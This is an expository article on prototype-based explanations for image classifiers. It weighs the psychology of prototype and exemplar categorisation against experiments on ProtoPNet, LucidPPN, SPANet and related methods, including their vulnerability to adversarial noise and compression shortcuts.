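Having many columns causes a further problem. Suppose each column independently adds 1 to the squared distance between two rows on average, with a standard deviation of 1. With four columns, the total averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2, or 50% of the average. With 500 columns, it averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 22, or 4.5%. All rows are then almost equally far apart, and "the most similar applicant" is hardly more similar than the rest. Comparing embeddings with fewer numbers can avoid this, but the designer then has to translate the result back into columns that a person can read.

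### Beyond fixed labels

Nearly all of these models are classifiers. They choose from a fixed list of labels, so each label can have its own prototypes or weights. A language model chooses each piece of its answer from a vocabulary of many thousands of words and word fragments. Someone designing a prototype-based explanation for it would first have to decide whether to explain a single word, a claim or the whole answer.

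According to Karolczak and Stefanowski, most feature attributions and counterfactuals are also designed for simple classification. Wei and Zhu haven't tested ProtoLens on translation or summarisation, and expect that adapting it could require major changes. Elhadri and colleagues list one model that goes a little beyond simple classification, ProtoVQA (2025), which answers questions about images using visual prototypes that depend on the question.

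Generative models can also help explain a classifier. Elhadri and colleagues suggest that a model trained on images and text could describe a prototype in words, for example as a bird's head with orange and blue colouring. This would provide a semantic comparison, which ProtoPNet's paired patches don't. But the description would be based on what the second model detects in the patch, which may not be what the classifier compared. Karolczak and Stefanowski give a similar warning about language models that explain predictions from tables. These models process numbers as pieces of text and can handle their size incorrectly, and swapping a table's rows and columns can change the models' output.

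## Do people organise information around prototypes?

The difficulty of reading a table with 500 columns is one part of a broader argument about the human mind. Karolczak and Stefanowski call prototypes "the cognitive path of least resistance", especially for people with no training in machine learning. Their argument has three steps:

1. People sort things by comparing them with typical cases.
2. People grasp an explanation more easily when it has the form of their own reasoning.
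3. Prototypes therefore suit people better than feature scores.

Karolczak and Stefanowski draw on Eleanor Rosch, the psychologist whose work in the 1970s made prototypes central to the study of concepts. As they describe her theory, people classify an object by comparing it with a "mental centroid", a representative case in the middle of the category. Someone given a decision boundary or a list of weights has to reconstruct that typical case from abstract constraints, and they call this extra work a translation tax.

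### Typical dots, typical furniture

In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort patterns of dots. Each pattern was a distorted version of one of a few originals, which the participants never saw during training. When tested later, they classified the originals more easily than other new patterns from the same categories. Training on more varied patterns also made people better at classifying highly distorted new ones.

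Posner and Keele concluded that people derive information about the prototype from the patterns they have stored, but their abstract leaves open when this happens. People might form the prototype during training, or they might store only the individual patterns and derive the prototype when they first see it.

In 1975 Rosch asked 200 American college students to rate how well various items exemplified "furniture". Chair and sofa came first, lamp came 31st and telephone came 60th. Rosch and Mervis report that people give such ratings reliably and that the ratings predict performance on other tasks. For instance, people are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a less typical bird is one. Typical members of a category also tend to share more attributes with the other members, so a category can be coherent even if no feature is common to all its members.

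Objects belong to categories at several levels, such as "animal", "bird" and "downy woodpecker". Rosch and her colleagues (1976) argue that one of these, the *basic level*, carries the most information and has the highest *cue validity*. Cue validity measures how reliably a feature indicates a category. If 80 of every 100 winged things someone meets are birds, wings have a cue validity of 0.8 for "bird". If one of the 100 is a downy woodpecker, wings have a cue validity of 0.01 for "downy woodpecker".

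This matters for the bird classifiers because species lie below the basic level. Most people have a clear idea of a typical bird but none of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, so the software has no mental prototype to match. Tversky and Hemenway's *Objects, Parts, and Categories* connects the basic level with parts. Birds and chairs have different parts, whereas two species of bird have the same parts and differ in colour, pattern or size. A matched pair of heads therefore doesn't tell beginners which property of the head separates one species from another, which is the information they need most.

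Rosch was more cautious than the "mental centroid" suggests. In a 1978 chapter, she proposed that category systems provide the most information for the least effort and that the perceived world already has structure. She wrote that these two principles concern how categories form in a culture, and that she did not intend them as a model of how adults process categories. The centroid is an interpretation of her findings, and a rival theory explains many of the same findings without it.

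### Remembering the cases instead

*Exemplar theory*, the rival to prototype theory, holds that people store individual members of a category, called exemplars, and compare a new item with all of them. They then choose the category whose exemplars have the greatest total similarity to the item. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed the theory in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky generalised it in 1986.

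The two theories can predict different categories for the same item. Suppose birds differ only in bill length. Category A contains birds with bill lengths of 1 and 9, category B contains birds with bill lengths of 6 and 7, and a new bird has a bill length of 9. In both theories, similarity usually falls exponentially with distance *d*, as exp(−*d*).

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1 and 9 | 6 and 7 |
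| Average (the prototype) | 5 | 6.5 |
| Distance from the new bird to the average | 4 | 2.5 |
| Similarity to the average | exp(−4) = 0.018 | exp(−2.5) = 0.082 |
| Summed similarity to the members | exp(−8) + exp(0) = 1.000 | exp(−3) + exp(−2) = 0.185 |

The prototype model classifies the new bird as B because B's average is nearer, while the exemplar model classifies it as A because the bird is identical to one already stored. Psychologists often turn similarities into probabilities by dividing each one by their sum. Here, the probability of A is 84% under the exemplar model, and the probability of B is 82% under the prototype model.

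Exemplar theory can also account for the dot patterns. If someone has stored members at 4 and 6, new items at 5 and 7 are equally far from the nearest stored member. But the item at 5 is close to both members, so its summed similarity is 0.74, compared with only 0.42 for the item at 7. The central item is therefore easier to classify, even though the person has not computed an average.

Medin and Schaffer designed an experiment around this kind of disagreement. Their items had four features, each with two possible values, written here as 1 and 0. The typical member of category A would be 1111. The training item 1110 has three typical features and 1010 has only two, so the prototype model predicts that 1110 is easier to learn. But 1110 differs by one feature from one other member of A and from two members of B, while 1010 differs by one feature from two members of A and none of B. People learned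 1010 more easily, as exemplar theory predicts.

Explanations that compare a new item with known ones could still work if exemplar theory is right, because people judge by resemblance under both theories. Several "prototype" models in machine learning are closer to exemplar theory. xDNN, for example, labels each item by its most similar stored image, so it would choose A if it had stored the bird at 9 as one of its prototypes. A designer should show the most typical member of a category if prototype theory is right, but a close match, however odd, if exemplar theory is right. Even a close match would be an incomplete explanation, because in exemplar theory every remembered member contributes to the total similarity.

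### Searching for prototypes in the brain

The two models often predict the same answers, so behaviour alone may not separate them. In *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*, Mack, Preston and Love (2013) looked for a difference in brain activity. Twenty people learned to sort nine objects, five in one category and four in the other, and then, in a scanner, sorted these and seven new objects. Only one person's answers clearly fitted one model better than the other.

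Mack and colleagues calculated how strongly each object should match the stored categories according to the exemplar and prototype models. They then tested how well patterns of brain activity predicted those values. Brain activity predicted the exemplar model's values better in 13 people, the prototype model's in one, and both equally well in the remaining six. To check the method, the team had also applied it to brain activity simulated from each model, and it identified the right one. They acknowledge that one study of one task can't settle the debate.

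Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020) got a different result with a different task in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*. They taught 29 people to recognise two species of cartoon animal. The animals had eight features, and each training animal differed from the typical member of its species in two of them. On tests during learning, people correctly classified 83% of the training animals and 77% of new animals that were equally far from the typical one. A pure prototype model can't explain that gap, because in such a model it makes no difference whether someone has seen an animal before. By the final test the gap was no longer statistically significant, and the prototype model was the better fit for 66% of the participants. Brain scans showed signs of both prototype and exemplar representations during learning, but only of prototypes at the end.

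Training people on animals this close to the typical member encourages them to form a prototype, as Bowman and colleagues point out. But people may form one even when the training discourages it. *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* describes an experiment in which 71 people learned to associate particular animals with particular scenes. The researchers expected them to rely on those memories, but the prototype model best fitted the responses of 58% of them and the exemplar model 20%. For most of the rest, neither model did reliably better than chance.

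Studies also disagree about where the brain represents prototypes. Bowman and colleagues found prototype representations in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus, regions that help combine related memories. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* reports them mainly in visual and parietal areas, with evidence against them in both the hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. It also found both prototype and exemplar representations in the same individuals. On present evidence, people can use either, and which they use depends heavily on the categories and how they learn them.

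### Half a million judgments of photographs

*Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) compared the theories on photographs rather than dots or cartoon animals, which have few features. Each of 2,570 people sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories such as bird, ship and truck, giving 511,400 judgments in total, or about 50 for each of the 10,000 images. The researchers described the images in five ways, from raw pixels to embeddings from trained networks, and fitted prototype and exemplar models to people's choices.

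The prototype models predicted people's judgments about as well as the exemplar models, even though they make one comparison per category instead of a thousand. The choice of image representation mattered much more than the choice between prototype and exemplar models. The models predicted judgments well when they used embeddings from two networks trained to classify images, but badly when they used raw pixels.

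Prototype and exemplar models performed equally well in this comparison, although the 2019 preprint, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks and cognitive models*, claimed that prototypes outperformed exemplars. Part of the explanation is mathematical. In simulations with few features and complicated categories, exemplar models gained an advantage as the number of training items grew, but with many features, both models did equally well. Battleday and colleagues also warn that the networks' training arranges the embeddings so that simple boundaries separate the categories, which favours prototypes. However, the two models also performed equally well on raw pixels, which don't give prototypes this advantage.

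The most successful prototype models also used part of the human data to learn how much each number in the embedding should count. In the preprint, an average with equal weights, which is much closer to what most prototype-based explanations compute, did worse than the networks' own output probabilities.

### Wholes and parts

Advocates of holistic explanations can also draw on research into whether people perceive wholes before parts. In 1977, David Navon showed people large letters made up of small ones, such as an H made of S's. People identified the large letter faster than the small ones. A conflicting large letter also slowed them down in naming the small ones, but conflicting small letters didn't interfere with naming the large one. In later experiments, this advantage depended on conditions such as the size of the figure, and it could reverse when the figure was very large.

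In a 1993 study by James Tanaka and Martha Farah, participants learned to name faces and then had to pick out, for example, Larry's nose from two noses. They did better when they saw the noses in Larry's face than when they saw them alone. Seeing the whole gave no such advantage for scrambled faces, upside-down faces or houses.

This is good evidence that people remember upright faces as more than a list of parts, so an explanation that shows only a cropped nose would discard information they normally use. It doesn't justify comparing whole houses, and it doesn't show whether birds are more like faces or houses in this respect. It also doesn't favour prototypes over saliency maps, because a saliency map leaves the whole photograph visible under its colours, while part-prototype models crop out pieces.

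### Similar in what respect?

Some categories have typical members without being organised around them. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate 4 as a better example of an even number than 106, and that they confirm the better examples faster. Rosch collected the same kinds of evidence for furniture, but an even number is strictly defined as one that divides by two, and everyone knows this. If a classifier for even numbers justified its answer for 106 by showing a 4, the user would not learn why 106 is even.

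Gregory Murphy and Medin argued in 1985 that people's theories about the world hold many categories together. In their example, a man jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed and onlookers conclude that he is drunk. Jumping into pools is probably not on anyone's list of typical features of drunk people, but drunkenness would explain what he did. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, an online teaching text, notes that people more easily learn concepts that fit what they already know. A doctor who understands a disease may therefore want to know how a shadow on a scan is connected with it, and she can't learn that from a typical scan.

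The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar is empty until someone says in what respect, because any two things are alike in countless ways. In his example of luggage at an airport check-in, which bags count as similar depends on who is comparing them. A bystander might group them by shape and colour, but a pilot cares about their weight and a passenger about their destination.

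Nosofsky's exemplar model addresses Goodman's objection by giving each feature an attention weight. Suppose a new bird differs from prototype P by 1 in colour and 4 in size, and from prototype Q by 3 in colour and 1 in size. With weights of 0.5 each, the weighted differences total 2.5 for P and 2.0 for Q, so the bird is more like Q. With weights of 0.9 for colour and 0.1 for size, the totals are 1.3 for P and 2.8 for Q, so the bird is more like P.

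These weights have experimental support. In the study by Mack and colleagues, the exemplar model matched brain activity better with attention weights than without them. So the psychology gives little reason to choose between comparing cases and weighting features, since its successful models of comparison do both. A classifier's embedding also determines the respects in which two images count as similar, but a pair of photographs doesn't show what those respects are.

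### Fast thinking and crowded memory

Karolczak and Stefanowski also appeal to the distinction, popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, analytical thinking (System 2). Feature scores require slow thinking because users have to weigh them against each other. Users who find this too demanding fall back on quick judgments and may trust the output because it looks rigorous. A prototype would let users grasp the gist quickly and think slowly only about cases that look wrong.

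They connect this with the *representativeness heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. But Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied this habit largely because it leads to errors. Suppose 90% of a rare bird species have a certain look, as do 10% of a common species that is 20 times as numerous. Among 10 rare birds and 200 common ones, 9 rare birds and 20 common ones have that look, so a bird with it is more than twice as likely to be common. Showing the user a photograph of a typical rare bird would push them towards the wrong answer.

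Karolczak and Stefanowski also expect prototypes to interrupt fast thinking, because a prototype that conflicts with the user's own idea of a typical case should prompt closer scrutiny. This could work when the model shows a garden feeder as typical of woodpeckers. It wouldn't have worked for the misclassified black-footed albatross, because the three sooty albatrosses shown looked like sensible matches. It also requires the user to have an idea of a typical case, which beginners often lack. In these cases, the ease that makes prototypes attractive may make a plausible error harder to notice.

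Karolczak and Stefanowski's remaining argument concerns working memory, which they take to hold seven items, give or take two. *Chunking*, or treating several items as one, is a way around this limit, and they propose that a prototypical part of a table can serve as a chunk.

Whether a user sees a prototype as one unit depends on what they know. Chess masters can reproduce a position from a real game after seeing it for a few seconds, because they recognise familiar groups of pieces, but they lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Similarly, an estate agent may recognise the luxury property in the earlier example at once, while a newcomer reads three separate conditions. Feature attribution could also provide this benefit by giving one score to the same group of columns, since the benefit comes from the grouping. Prototypes can also overload memory. Karolczak and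 Stefanowski acknowledge that accurate methods often produce too many of them, and ProtoPNet's ten parts per species already exceed their limit.

### From sorting to understanding

The second step of the argument would need its own evidence even if psychologists agreed on the first, because people can reach a judgment in one way and explain it in another. An experienced birdwatcher may recognise a red-bellied woodpecker instantly, but if a friend asks how she knows, she will probably mention its red crown and barred back. Many field guides combine the two approaches, with a picture of a typical bird and arrows to the marks that distinguish it from similar species. Karolczak and Stefanowski themselves describe human reasoning as contrastive: people want to know why one outcome occurred instead of another. Showing someone a typical red-bellied woodpecker doesn't on its own explain why the bird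 they saw isn't a downy woodpecker.

They support the second step by citing the view that people fit explanations to their existing mental schemas, and that the closeness of the fit determines how much they trust the system. But someone can trust an explanation and still misunderstand it. For example, a classifier might compare photographs of birds just as exemplar theory describes, but base the comparison on the garden feeders in them. A birdwatcher who assumed it was comparing the birds would understand its method but misunderstand the reasons for its classifications.

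If an explanation resembles human categorisation, people will plausibly find it familiar and quick to read, at least for categories they already know, but the resemblance doesn't show that they will understand it. To test understanding, researchers have to give people the explanation and see whether they can, for example, predict the model's next answer or catch its mistakes. Karolczak and Stefanowski concede that the cognitive benefits they describe remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings, and that many evaluations measure users' satisfaction instead of their performance.

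## Does the model mean by "similar" what a person means?

A person who sees two matched patches has to guess in what respect they match. Goodman objected to claims of similarity that leave this unstated. People tend to rely on shape. Networks trained on general photographs often rely on texture, and some on colour, according to experiments cited in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020). A person and a model can therefore agree that two patches are alike for different reasons.

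Chen and colleagues looked up the patches nearest to individual prototypical parts of ProtoPNet and concluded that those nearest to the same part generally share one meaning. For one part, the patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers.

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) describe a ProtoPNet that sorted photographs into 30 general categories with 97.0% accuracy, but matched a part showing the skis of a snowmobile to wheels, tracks and whole vehicles. When they cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of the three best-matching parts came from other species. These are selected examples, and the coarse heat maps may explain some of the mismatches. Still, a model can evidently be very accurate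 without matching parts the way people would.

### Finding a head on a stomach

ProtoPNet's explanations make sense to a person only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to that person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* and test each direction with an experiment.

One experiment tested whether image parts that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to a person. It started with a correctly labelled photograph in which the network had matched a stored head to the bird's head. A change to the pixels, of at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, was calculated to lower the similarity score at the head and raise it somewhere else. The photograph looked the same to a person, but the network now matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received. It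 still gave the right species.

They repeated this on 200 correctly labelled photographs, trying to move each of the five best-matching parts. At least one part moved to a wrong place in 99.5% of the photographs with one image network and in 93.0% with another.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tried to remedy this with *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from pictures that already contain such noise. It reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the second.

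The noise has to be calculated from the network's weights, so it won't appear by accident in an ordinary photograph. The noise matters more if someone wants to deceive a person checking the model.

### Half the birds in low-quality JPEG

Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment doesn't involve an attacker. It uses JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding detail and leaves faint traces in the picture. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed all the training photographs of those species to 20% quality, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. They then tested it on photographs compressed in the same way and on the originals.

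| Image network | Accuracy, compressed as in training (%) | Accuracy, original photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both tests, so the whole loss comes from the species with compressed training photographs. If the two groups have about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on those species fell by 63 to 72 points. The network had learned to use compression traces as evidence of those species.

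When Hoffmann and colleagues replaced a compressed test photograph with the original, which looks almost the same to a person, the score of its best-matching prototype dropped sharply and other prototypes moved to the top of the list. A user would not have discovered this sensitivity to compression from the explanations, which paired a piece of a bird with a similar piece of another bird.

This is a shortcut like the coloured squares painted next to the birds in an earlier experiment, except that a person could have seen the squares. It could easily arise in a hospital if most scans of one disease came from one machine. Hoffmann and colleagues worry about medical images in particular, because people are worse at spotting a strange match in a scan than in a photograph of a bird.

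The remedy took much less effort this time. They gave every training picture a 50% chance of compression, whatever its species, so that compression traces no longer indicated the species. Accuracy was then between 74.6% and 77.7% on both kinds of test photograph. The similarity scores became steadier but still varied somewhat. This remedy only works for irrelevant features that someone has already identified.

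### Changing one property at a time

Nauta and colleagues measure which visible properties a match depends on. Their software makes five altered versions of a photograph:

- For lower contrast, it blends every pixel with the picture's average grey.
- For lower saturation, it blends the picture with its own greyscale version.
- For a different hue, it shifts all the colours, for example from blue to purple.
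- For a different shape, it bends the picture along a wave.
- For less texture, it smooths the surface with a noise-removal filter.

ProtoPNet then compares each version with the same prototypical part, at the same place in the picture. The drop in the similarity score is the property's importance. Suppose the head in a new photograph scores 4.61 against the stored head of a red-bellied woodpecker:

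| Altered property | New score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 3.26 | 4.61 − 3.26 = 1.35 |
| Texture | 3.93 | 0.68 |
| Shape | 4.43 | 0.18 |
| Saturation | 4.47 | 0.14 |
| Contrast | 4.56 | 0.05 |

The birdwatcher learns that this match depends mostly on colour, so the red crown is a better guess than the bill.

The method describes a part in general by averaging these drops over all the training photographs, giving more weight to photographs that contain the part. Suppose the drop for hue is 1.5 in a photograph that scores 4 and 0 in one that scores 1. The weighted average is (1.5 × 4 + 0 × 1) / 5 = 1.2. A plain average would be 0.75, because a photograph without the part would count as evidence that hue doesn't matter.

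The results differed from some natural guesses. For one part, which shows red webbed feet, hue mattered most, and the best matches from other species had red feet without webs. A person might have thought this part stood for swimming birds. For another part, which shows a red eye, hue mattered little, and the best matches were birds with light and dark stripes around a dark eye.

However, the scores are better for finding the parts that depend most on hue than for showing whether the whole network relies more on hue than on shape. Nauta and colleagues tuned the five alterations so that each moved the training photographs' embeddings by the same average distance. This stops a drastic change of hue from outweighing a mild change of shape. But if a network was barely sensitive to hue, the hue would have to be changed more to reach that distance.

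Nauta and colleagues also claim that the general scores don't differ significantly between training and test photographs, but they report p-values far below 0.001, which would normally mean that they do. The alterations overlap, since smoothing the texture can also blur a shape.

Even when a score correctly shows that colour is important, a user will want to know which colour, as Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) point out in *LucidPPN*.

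### Several pictures for one prototype

ProtoConcepts, the method in *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), shows several patches for each prototype so that users can find the property the patches share. It can modify ProtoPNet and several of its successors.

An ordinary prototypical part is a single point in the embedding space. ProtoConcepts replaces it with a ball, and every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score. If a ball extends to a squared distance of 0.05 from its center, patches at 0.01 and 0.03 both score 3.04. Because the scores are equal, the software can show any training patches in the ball as pictures of the prototype, and it doesn't need to project the prototype onto a single patch.

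The balls can be too small or too large. In one test with 202 prototypes, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 balls with any training patches inside. The method removes empty balls because they give a person nothing to inspect, and accuracy fell to 81.5%. With a radius of 4.5, 188 balls remained and accuracy was 85.2%, about the same as for the unmodified model. Balls that are too large contain patches with nothing recognisable in common.

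For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet showed one patch with a red throat, and a user would conclude that the red mattered. The ProtoConcepts version showed several patches, some with red throats and some with grey. The model seems to have matched the grey head and its transition to the white breast.

Ma and colleagues asked people recruited online to use the explanations to identify which of two species the model had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, which is no better than chance.

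A person who sees several pictures can rule out a property in which they differ, such as the red throat, but can't tell which of their shared properties the model uses. Five pictures of woodpecker heads usually share a colour, a shape and a background of bark. They could also all come from compressed files without anyone noticing.

The way example pictures are chosen also matters. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) reports that prototypes learned without labels capture coherent themes such as faces, zebras and crowds. To illustrate a prototype, the researchers can optionally use a second network, CLIP, to group the strongest matches and select 20 that belong together. This makes the gallery easier to read, but it could also discard the pictures that show the prototype responding to something else. The researchers sensibly compare the galleries with and without this step.

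### Separating colour from the rest

LucidPPN, by Pach and colleagues, separates colour from other properties before making any comparison. One branch of the network receives only a greyscale version of the photograph and scores shape and texture. The other receives a very small colour version and processes each pixel separately, so it can detect colours but not outlines.

LucidPPN multiplies the shape and colour scores at each position. A head with the right shape and the wrong colour might score 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The model keeps the highest product for each part and averages these over the parts of a species. It uses the same parts for every species, and learns them from a second network that divides birds into regions. A user can therefore compare the bellies of two species and see that they differ only in colour. The display shows grey patches, a bar with the matching colours, and colour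 patches.

To test how much colour matters, Pach and colleagues changed the hues of the bird photographs without changing their brightness.

| Model | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy with changed hues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9 | 53.0 |
| LucidPPN, greyscale branch only | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| LucidPPN, both branches | 81.9 | 71.7 |

The greyscale branch's input stayed the same, so its output could not change. Colour adds only 1.6 points to LucidPPN's accuracy when it is right but lowers it by 8.6 when it is wrong. LucidPPN multiplies the colour and shape scores, so a bad colour score can cancel a good match in shape. On photographs of cars, where one car model comes in many colours, the colour branch added nothing.

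Thirty people who saw LucidPPN's explanations guessed which of two species the model had chosen, and they were right 67.9% of the time. Another thirty saw PIP-Net's explanations and were right 60.0% of the time. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.044). The study used only photographs that both models had labelled correctly.

Unlike the importance scores of Nauta and colleagues, LucidPPN's separation is built into the model, but it separates out only colour. Shape, texture and contrast remain mixed in one score. A greyscale picture also preserves light and dark, so both branches receive the difference between a black crown and a white one.

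### Prototypes described in words

All of these methods still leave the user to put into words what matches, whereas a semantic comparison supplies the words. *Semantic Prototypes* (Menis-Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) describes each picture as a set of objects and each object as a set of attributes. It measures similarity between these descriptions, without using a network's embeddings. The descriptions don't include relations such as "to the left of".

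The method looks for rules that cover many items of one class and none of any other. It starts with the description of one picture, merges it with a similar one from the same class, and keeps only what the two share. Suppose two artificial pictures belong to the same class:

- Picture 1 has a small blue metal cube and a small red rubber sphere.
- Picture 2 has a small green metal cube and a small yellow metal sphere.

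The merged description is "a small metal cube and a small sphere". If no picture from another class fits it, the method accepts the merger and tries the next picture. The prototype is the real picture that fits the finished rule with the fewest extra details, and the user sees the picture and the rule together. The rule the method found here, "a small metal cube and a small sphere", is the dataset's own definition of one of its classes. A bounding box around the two objects couldn't have shown whether their colour, size, shape or material mattered.

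For two similar gulls, the rules mention the ring-billed gull's black ring, black tail and yellow eyes, and the glaucous-winged gull's pink legs and black eyes. ProtoPNet's parts for these species showed wings or background.

Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested how well different types of examples teach people to tell birds apart. Twenty doctoral students in computer science studied four examples of each of two similar species, then sorted ten new photographs. Each student did this once with each type of example, using different birds each time.

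| Study material | Correct answers (%) | Students who preferred it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 69.0 | 0 |
| ProtoPNet's parts | 77.4 | 15 |
| Random photographs | 77.7 | 10 |
| ProtoPNet's parts with importance scores | 80.0 | 5 |
| Typical whole photographs | 81.4 | 20 |
| Semantic prototypes with rules | 83.1 | 50 |

Rules without pictures did worst, because people who had never seen the birds interpreted phrases such as "a plain pattern on its head" differently. Several students ignored ProtoPNet's boxes and looked for their own patterns. Semantic prototypes did less than two points better than typical photographs, a difference that could easily be chance with twenty people.

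The study measures what people learned about birds, and the method can explain only the birds, because it uses a dataset's labels and descriptions and involves no classifier. Even if a network had recognised the gulls by compression traces, the rules would still mention the black ring. Someone could fit rules to a network's answers instead of the true labels, but those rules would only describe when the network gives each answer, using descriptions that may not include the real reason.

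Writing the descriptions also takes a lot of labour. People recorded attributes by hand for the bird collection and for some collections of sounds and medical data, but most datasets have none. Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model, a network trained on both pictures and text, could write the descriptions. That would save labour but bring back an opaque network, which their method was meant to avoid.

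### Pointing and naming

*Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis* (Wan, Wang and Chen, 2024) presents SPANet, a classifier that combines matched parts with words. The paper starts from the observation that people explain a judgement by pointing to features and naming them at the same time, as in "this is a cat because it has pointed ears here and a bushy tail there."

SPANet compares patches with prototypical parts much as ProtoPNet does, but its embeddings come from CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in the same space. SPANet can therefore name a prototype using the phrase closest to it. For a parakeet auklet, its three main matches were "black nape" (contributing 4.044 points), "white belly" (3.254) and "bill shorter than head" (3.212).

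CLIP's original training didn't cover birds well enough for this, so Wan and colleagues trained it further on captions and on 112 attributes from the bird collection. They assigned the attributes by species. If more than half of a species' photographs showed a black nape, for example, they gave that attribute to every photograph of the species, even those where the nape wasn't visible. They had no such records for cars, and used GPT-4 to write the captions and suggest 20 attributes. For both birds and cars, the labels didn't include where in a picture an attribute appears.

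This explains why some of the names are wrong. SPANet labeled other parts of the bird "blue forehead" and "hook-shaped bill". In one study, 15 participants chose SPANet's explanation as the most convincing in 33% of cases without the names and 43% with them. When the names included wrong body parts, its share fell by about ten points, which canceled the gain from adding names.

SPANet chooses a species from the distances between patches and prototypes, so deleting every name from a trained SPANet would leave its answers the same. The names are therefore a post-hoc explanation, unlike the pointing, which is built in. A prototype named "black nape" may respond to the feathers' texture instead of their color. The name would be misleading if changing the nape from black to white, using the alterations of Nauta and colleagues, barely lowered the score.

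The descriptions help to shape SPANet's embedding during training. With ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.7% when training included captions and attributes, compared with 84.5% for the black box. But the descriptions' effect on the embedding doesn't guarantee that any particular name is correct.

### Training networks on people's judgements

Another approach is to change the embedding until its distances agree with people's judgements. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) does this for general image networks. Google DeepMind (2025), where part of the team works, illustrates the problem with an odd-one-out task, which involves picking the picture that doesn't belong. Most people shown a lorry, a ship and a cat would pick the cat, which implies that they find the lorry and the ship more like each other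 than like the cat.

According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, ordinary networks often fail to capture the different levels of categories, from "pet dog" up to "animal". BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the research, adds that these networks struggle with things that are related in meaning but look different. The researchers' method, AligNet, trains a "teacher" network to imitate people's similarity judgements, then uses it to adjust other networks.

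ProtoPNet, LucidPPN and SPANet are older than AligNet and don't use it. Google DeepMind reports that the adjusted networks are more robust and generalise better, but neither result shows that people would understand their matches better. The adjusted networks would be simple to try with whole-item prototypes, because a classifier like the one in *IDEAL* keeps its image network unchanged and could use an adjusted one instead. This might help, because the prototype models that best predicted how people sorted photographs also used human data to weight the numbers in the embedding.

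The benefit for matched parts is harder to predict. Judgements about lorries and cats concern whole objects, whereas ProtoPNet compares small patches of birds that most people can't tell apart. Agreement at one level also may not carry over to another. *MAME*, a study of how people and networks perceive altered images, found close agreement on high-level features but not on low-level processing, and compression traces are low-level.

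In some fields, full agreement between the model and people would also be undesirable. A network that reads scans may be valuable because it responds to a sign of disease that doctors haven't noticed, and an embedding trained to match doctors' judgements of similarity could lose that sign.

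## Do the prototypes shown account for the decision?

A part-prototype model can faithfully explain its decision even if its measure of similarity differs from people's. Many researchers regard these models as faithful by construction. According to Elhadri and colleagues, ProtoPNet is usually called interpretable because its last step is a simple weighted sum, the sum uses only the prototypes' scores, and the prototypes are meaningful parts of the training data.

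The claim is correct for the weighted sum. Anyone can multiply the woodpecker's scores by their weights, add the products and check that they give the model's total. But most ordinary image networks also end in a weighted sum, and people don't usually call them interpretable for that reason. ProtoPNet adds a picture for each term of the sum. The claim doesn't extend to these pictures, the network that computes the embeddings, the box drawn around a matching part, or the choice of which few of the 2,000 parts to display.

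### A box around the wrong pixels

Each embedding in ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid can depend on more of the photograph than its own square, which is 32 pixels wide, because every layer of the network mixes neighbouring areas. If each layer combines three positions across, an embedding draws on 3 pixels across after one layer, 5 after two and 21 after ten, and the number grows faster if the network also shrinks the grid along the way. The region that can affect an embedding is its *receptive field*. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that in a deep network this may be the entire photograph. They found that ProtoPNet's code calculates the size of the receptive field but never uses it. The code draws the boxes as if each score depended only on its own square.

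*This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) instead traces the score back through the network. Its method, *prototypical relevance propagation* (PRP), treats a prototype's similarity score as a quantity of relevance. Working backwards layer by layer, it divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. In a simplified case, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, the first gets 4 and the second gets 2. The exact rule differs between layers. At the pixels, the shares form a heat map, which is a feature attribution for the similarity score rather than for the label.

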